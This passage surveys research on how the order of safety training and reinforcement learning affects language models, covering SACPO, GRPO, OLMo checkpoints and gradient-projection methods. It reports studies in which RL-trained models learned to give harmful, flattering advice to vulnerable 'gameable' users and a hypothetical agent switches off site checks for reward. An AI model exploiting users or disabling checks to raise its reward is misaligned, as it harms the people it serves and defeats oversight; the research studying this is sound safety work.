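advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a model learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same score. If the agent in the example is trained on reward first and then samples responses in groups of eight, it will switch off the checks in all eight responses in 86 percent of the groups. With safety training first, fewer than 1 percent of the groups will contain eight identical responses.

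The size of the handicap depends on the penalty. If b were 1, the agent would still improve the code 24 percent of the time after reward training, but at 0.05 it would do so only about twice in a billion attempts, and safety training on the agent's own samples would have almost no chance of finding the right behavior. Real runs usually stop well before the theoretical optimum, which makes the problem less extreme but also means that the two training orders may not produce the same final agent.

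### Testing both orders

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) derives SACPO, a method intended as a simpler alternative to Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF trains for helpfulness and harmlessness at once, while SACPO trains for one and then the other. The penalty in the second stage is b/λ, so a larger λ lowers this penalty and gives the second goal more weight. A developer can use a different algorithm and dataset for each stage and test the model in between.

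The experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used a public dataset in which experts had ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both training stages used direct preference optimization (DPO). GPT-4 then compared the finished models' answers with the starting model's on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies.

The two orders generally produced comparable models, as the theory predicts, but the results sometimes differed, most noticeably when safety came first and the second-stage penalty was 0.01. Wachi and colleagues have no definite explanation, but suggest that limits of the model or of DPO's optimization may be responsible. Training for helpfulness and then safety beat Safe RLHF on both measures.

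Part of the gap may come from the first-stage penalty, which was 0.1 when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first. With a second-stage penalty of 0.01, the theoretical optimum is proportional to exp(10r + 100g) for helpfulness first and exp(100r + 100g) for safety first. The safety-first model should therefore give helpfulness ten times as much weight as the helpfulness-first model does, so the two would have differed even with perfect training.

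The test also avoids the main practical difficulty, because DPO learns from fixed pairs and can therefore show a model a safe response that it would almost never produce on its own. The experiment is fairly good evidence that order matters little for preference optimization at this scale, but much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts.

### Earlier safety training as a buffer

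On-policy learning can also help developers. If earlier safety training has made a harmful response very rare, the model seldom produces it and so is seldom rewarded for it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) looked for this effect in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* by training models with a reward that could favor harmful behavior.

They used 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families. The models talked to simulated users, and another language model estimated how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that they would be pleased by a response that was bad for them. There were three environments:

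- **Therapy Talk.** The model acts as a therapist for people with ongoing problems such as substance abuse. Its instructions describe gameable users as insecure and easily persuaded.
- **Action Advice.** The model is a general assistant, and users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time. It can recognize gameable users only by their validation-seeking style.
- **Political QA.** Users ask about politics, and those with entrenched views like answers that agree with them.

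The models could also earn reward safely, for example by asking the user questions in the two advice environments. Each run used GRPO for 300 steps, with three runs per model and environment. A separate language model scored how harmful the responses were, and the main measure was how much worse the trained model treated gameable users than other users. In one Action Advice example, a trained model urged an aspiring fashion model to take up smoking to stay thin, but suggested healthy ways to relax to a cautious new parent.

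In Therapy Talk, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. To test whether size itself was protective, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter base models that had never had chat or safety training. Both learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while 7-billion-parameter chat models exploited users little or not at all.

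This is direct evidence that training before reinforcement learning can limit the harmful behavior a model learns during it. Safety training may not account for the whole effect, because chat models have also learned to follow instructions, including the instruction to act as a therapist. The study included only two base models. It also doesn't compare safety training before and after reinforcement learning, because no model received it after.

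#### Where larger models did worse

The relation with model size reversed in the other two environments, where larger models exploited gameable users more. The correlation was 0.81 in Action Advice and 0.72 in Political QA. This reversal doesn't show that safety training made anything worse in those environments, because the paper reports the comparison with base models only for Therapy Talk.

To find the cause, the team changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk only after the team also described the users' vulnerabilities in the instructions and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants approval.

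Testing the models before reinforcement learning would not have revealed which ones were at risk. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started Therapy Talk with no measurable exploitation. In the 4-billion-parameter model, exploitation stayed at that level for half of training, then rose sharply and ended higher than in the two smallest models. Most standard safety benchmarks also failed to predict the outcome. A test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) predicted it well in Action Advice but not in Therapy Talk.

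The late rise fits the website example, where the agent switches off the checks about once in 6,000 attempts after safety training. A whole run in this study had only 3,000 responses, so a short run might never encounter the behavior. But if the reward for switching off the checks were 4 instead of 2, the final policy would do so 98 percent of the time, whichever training came first. Earlier safety training can therefore delay a bad outcome without preventing it, if the reward for harm is large enough and training lasts long enough.

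The protection may also depend on the learning method. Eshuijs and colleagues contrast GRPO with an earlier project that collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst. Selecting extremes from a large pool makes a rare harmful strategy much more likely to enter the training data. The researchers expect even less protection when the training examples come from a different model.

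### Capability first, then both together

Some developers put the main safety stage after the capability stage. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COSMO-RL*, used three steps to train models that reason about images and text. Supervised fine-tuning taught a reasoning style, a first stage of reinforcement learning improved general capability, and a second stage rewarded safety, good values and capability together.

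They give two reasons for putting safety training after task training. Models tend to forget safety training when they later train on complex tasks, and a more capable model is better at recognizing a dangerous request. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), which describes a related project with the same two stages, adds that safety tasks are usually simpler than long reasoning problems, and that training on the harder problems first keeps the safety tasks from overwriting what the model learned from them. The SafeWork-R1 team also kept safety examples in a later stage that taught the model to reason more briefly, so it was still maintaining safety late in the run.

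The results for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model were strong on most tests.

| Measure | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average on four safety benchmarks | 63.4% | 85.2% |
| Average on five reasoning benchmarks | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Following detailed instructions | 86.3% | 74.9% |

Better safety evidently doesn't have to reduce reasoning ability. The paper describes the 11.4-point loss in the last row as no significant drop, which is hard to accept, though its discussion section acknowledges tension between safety and instruction following. The model also improved on the one safety benchmark of the four that tests for unnecessary refusals, so excessive caution probably doesn't fully explain the loss.

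Ding and colleagues report no run with safety before capability or with all the goals mixed from the start, so their experiments don't show that capability has to come first. Their ablation comparing staged with joint training varies the order of images and text. The jointly trained model handled 55 percent of unsafe situations correctly on one benchmark, compared with 23 percent when images came first and 32 percent when text came first. This favors mixing different kinds of material over training on them one after another.

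### Safety preferences before task training

Verma's book recommends a different order for agents that act on a user's behalf. Its example is a web agent that carries out requests such as changing the address on an account. The agent first learns the format of valid actions from supervised examples, then learns to act safely through DPO, and finally learns to complete tasks through reinforcement learning.

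The safety preferences come from a program that passes or fails each action. The developer finds two attempts that reached the same page, where one took an acceptable action and the other didn't, and pairs those two actions. For instance, the agent should prefer setting a form's priority field to "High" when the user asked for that. Comparing single actions matters because most of the actions in a failed attempt are usually good. According to Verma, pairing whole attempts instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5 percent.

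This plan puts safety training before task training because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks will otherwise give up politeness or break a rule to finish a few more. The order also matters because a web agent, like a robot, can do damage while it is still in training. Verma insists on practice in a copy of the website, where a mistaken deletion has no consequences, but safer habits at the start would help if the agent reached the real site anyway.

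This is an experienced practitioner's argument, and the book doesn't back it with a comparison of the two orders. The plan also lets the agent finish reinforcement learning without a safety check. To move on from DPO, the agent must pass more of the safety checks than before, but to finish reinforcement learning it needs only rising task success and continued variety in its behavior. The developer doesn't test safety again until the final evaluation. If the task reward ignores safety, the KL penalty is the main thing preserving the effects of DPO, and Verma warns that a weak penalty lets the model drift into exploiting its reward.

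*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) offers some support for a preference stage before reinforcement learning. It describes models that handle images and text and learn to check requests for danger in a structured way. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO (the preference stage) and then GRPO (the reinforcement learning stage) consistently gave better results than the same sequence without DPO. DPO raised average safety scores by 4.9 points in a 3-billion-parameter model and by 3.8 in a 7-billion-parameter one. However, the GRPO stage also rewarded safe reasoning, and the models with DPO had more training, so the comparison shows that the extra stage helped but doesn't establish that it had to come before GRPO.

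Too much early safety training can also make later reinforcement learning less effective. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a short round of supervised fine-tuning, based on 1,000 harmful prompts, before reinforcement learning for safety. Using a lower learning rate and stopping early kept the model's responses varied, which made the later stage work better. If a model already gives the same refusal every time, GRPO can't improve it because there are no differences between attempts to learn from.

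### How much safety reasoning training costs

In tests of one fully open model family, safety both rose and fell during post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 12 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. One branch became an ordinary assistant and another a reasoning model, each through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how often some of these models gave unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests.

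| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Finished assistant | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Finished reasoning model | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Both finished models were much safer than the base model, but the reasoning model gave unsafe answers considerably more often than the assistant. The safest checkpoint was the assistant branch right after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then made both branches less safe, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss on SORRY-Bench.

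The DPO result is a reason not to treat every preference stage as safety training, because the stage's effect depends on the preference pairs, as it did in Bhatia and colleagues' work.

The results for models that skipped the earlier stages are also consistent with the idea of a buffer. Reinforcement learning on general tasks made the base model less safe on both tests, and reinforcement learning on math raised its unsafe rate on AILuminate from 35.4 to 39.2 percent. But the branches differed in their data and goals, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reasoning training or of its place in the sequence.

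Kutasov and colleagues' Claude models kept the benefit of constitution documents through reinforcement learning, but in their case the reward favored harmless behavior.

### How much capability later safety training costs

Restoring safety after reinforcement learning can reduce reasoning ability, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. *ThinkSafe* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning training can weaken safety and that safety training can weaken reasoning. It proposes having the reasoning model write its own safety examples, with some steering toward refusal, and then training the model on them. These examples resemble the model's usual reasoning, so learning from them should disrupt that reasoning less than imitating another model would.

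The training method may matter as much as the timing. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares two ways of adding safety to a finished 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using the same safety data. Supervised fine-tuning made the model much safer and left its score on a math competition about the same. Reinforcement learning improved safety and slightly raised the math score. The competition has only 30 problems, so the small gain may not mean much, but the result shows that safety training at the end doesn't always make a model much less capable.

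Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax precisely. Let J(θ) be a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterward:

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

They then ask when a single training step causes such a loss. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the learning rate. Adding the safety gradient to a step of reasoning training lowers the reasoning score by about

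−η (g_s · g_r)

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and safety training costs nothing. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and reasoning suffers. In that case, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

For example, suppose the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the formula adds (1, 0) to the safety gradient and gives (0, 2). The step still improves safety in the second direction and no longer opposes the reasoning gradient in the first.

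Sun and colleagues first use a supervised warm-up to teach the model to assess whether requests are dangerous. They then train it on safety and reasoning problems together, choosing the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. They report better safety than earlier methods, fewer unnecessary refusals and no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

The guarantee holds approximately for small steps, and only for abilities that the reasoning problems measure, so it is narrower than the paper's claim to eliminate the tax. Other abilities can get worse while reasoning scores rise, as instruction following did in the model trained by Ding and colleagues. The correction also gives reasoning priority over safety in every conflict. A developer who cares more about safety could do the reverse by removing the part of the reasoning gradient that makes the model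 less safe.

### How early reinforcement learning can begin

All of these projects apply reinforcement learning to models that have finished pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can start earlier. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality math, and saved copies of the model during pretraining. They then trained the copies with GRPO on grade-school math problems, rewarding correct final answers.

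When applied to a copy of the model that had seen only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 2 to about 18 percent. For some copies between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, it failed to improve the model under some random seeds, and the headline figures leave out those failures. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning when each problem came with one example solution.

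The 2 percent starting point is close to the 1.8 percent in the website example, so a model may be able to learn from good responses even when they are this rare. The comparison is loose, because the 2 percent is an average and may include some easy problems that the model solves fairly often. Copies that more often solved a problem within several attempts before reinforcement learning generally did better after it.

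On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning on the base model was less effective than supervised fine-tuning. A model with four times as many parameters scored higher but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly math and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from reinforcement learning. If safety works the same way, relevant text in pretraining could make later safety training more effective, as Tice and colleagues hoped their stories about aligned AIs would.

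The order of training also mattered in the experiment. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved the model's first answers but slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model improved both. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

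Bansal and colleagues then combined the two methods by averaging, at each step, an update from example solutions and an update from the model's own attempts. This gave the best results within 32 attempts and preserved general ability, though first answers were less accurate than with either method alone. A developer could combine safety examples with task training in the same way, but the team tested this approach only on math.

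Safety training by reinforcement learning probably can't begin as early as 4 billion tokens into training. At that point, a small model is unlikely to be able to write usable instructions for anything dangerous, so nearly all of its attempts would count as harmless, including the incoherent ones. A safety score would give it little to learn from until it is capable enough to do harm.
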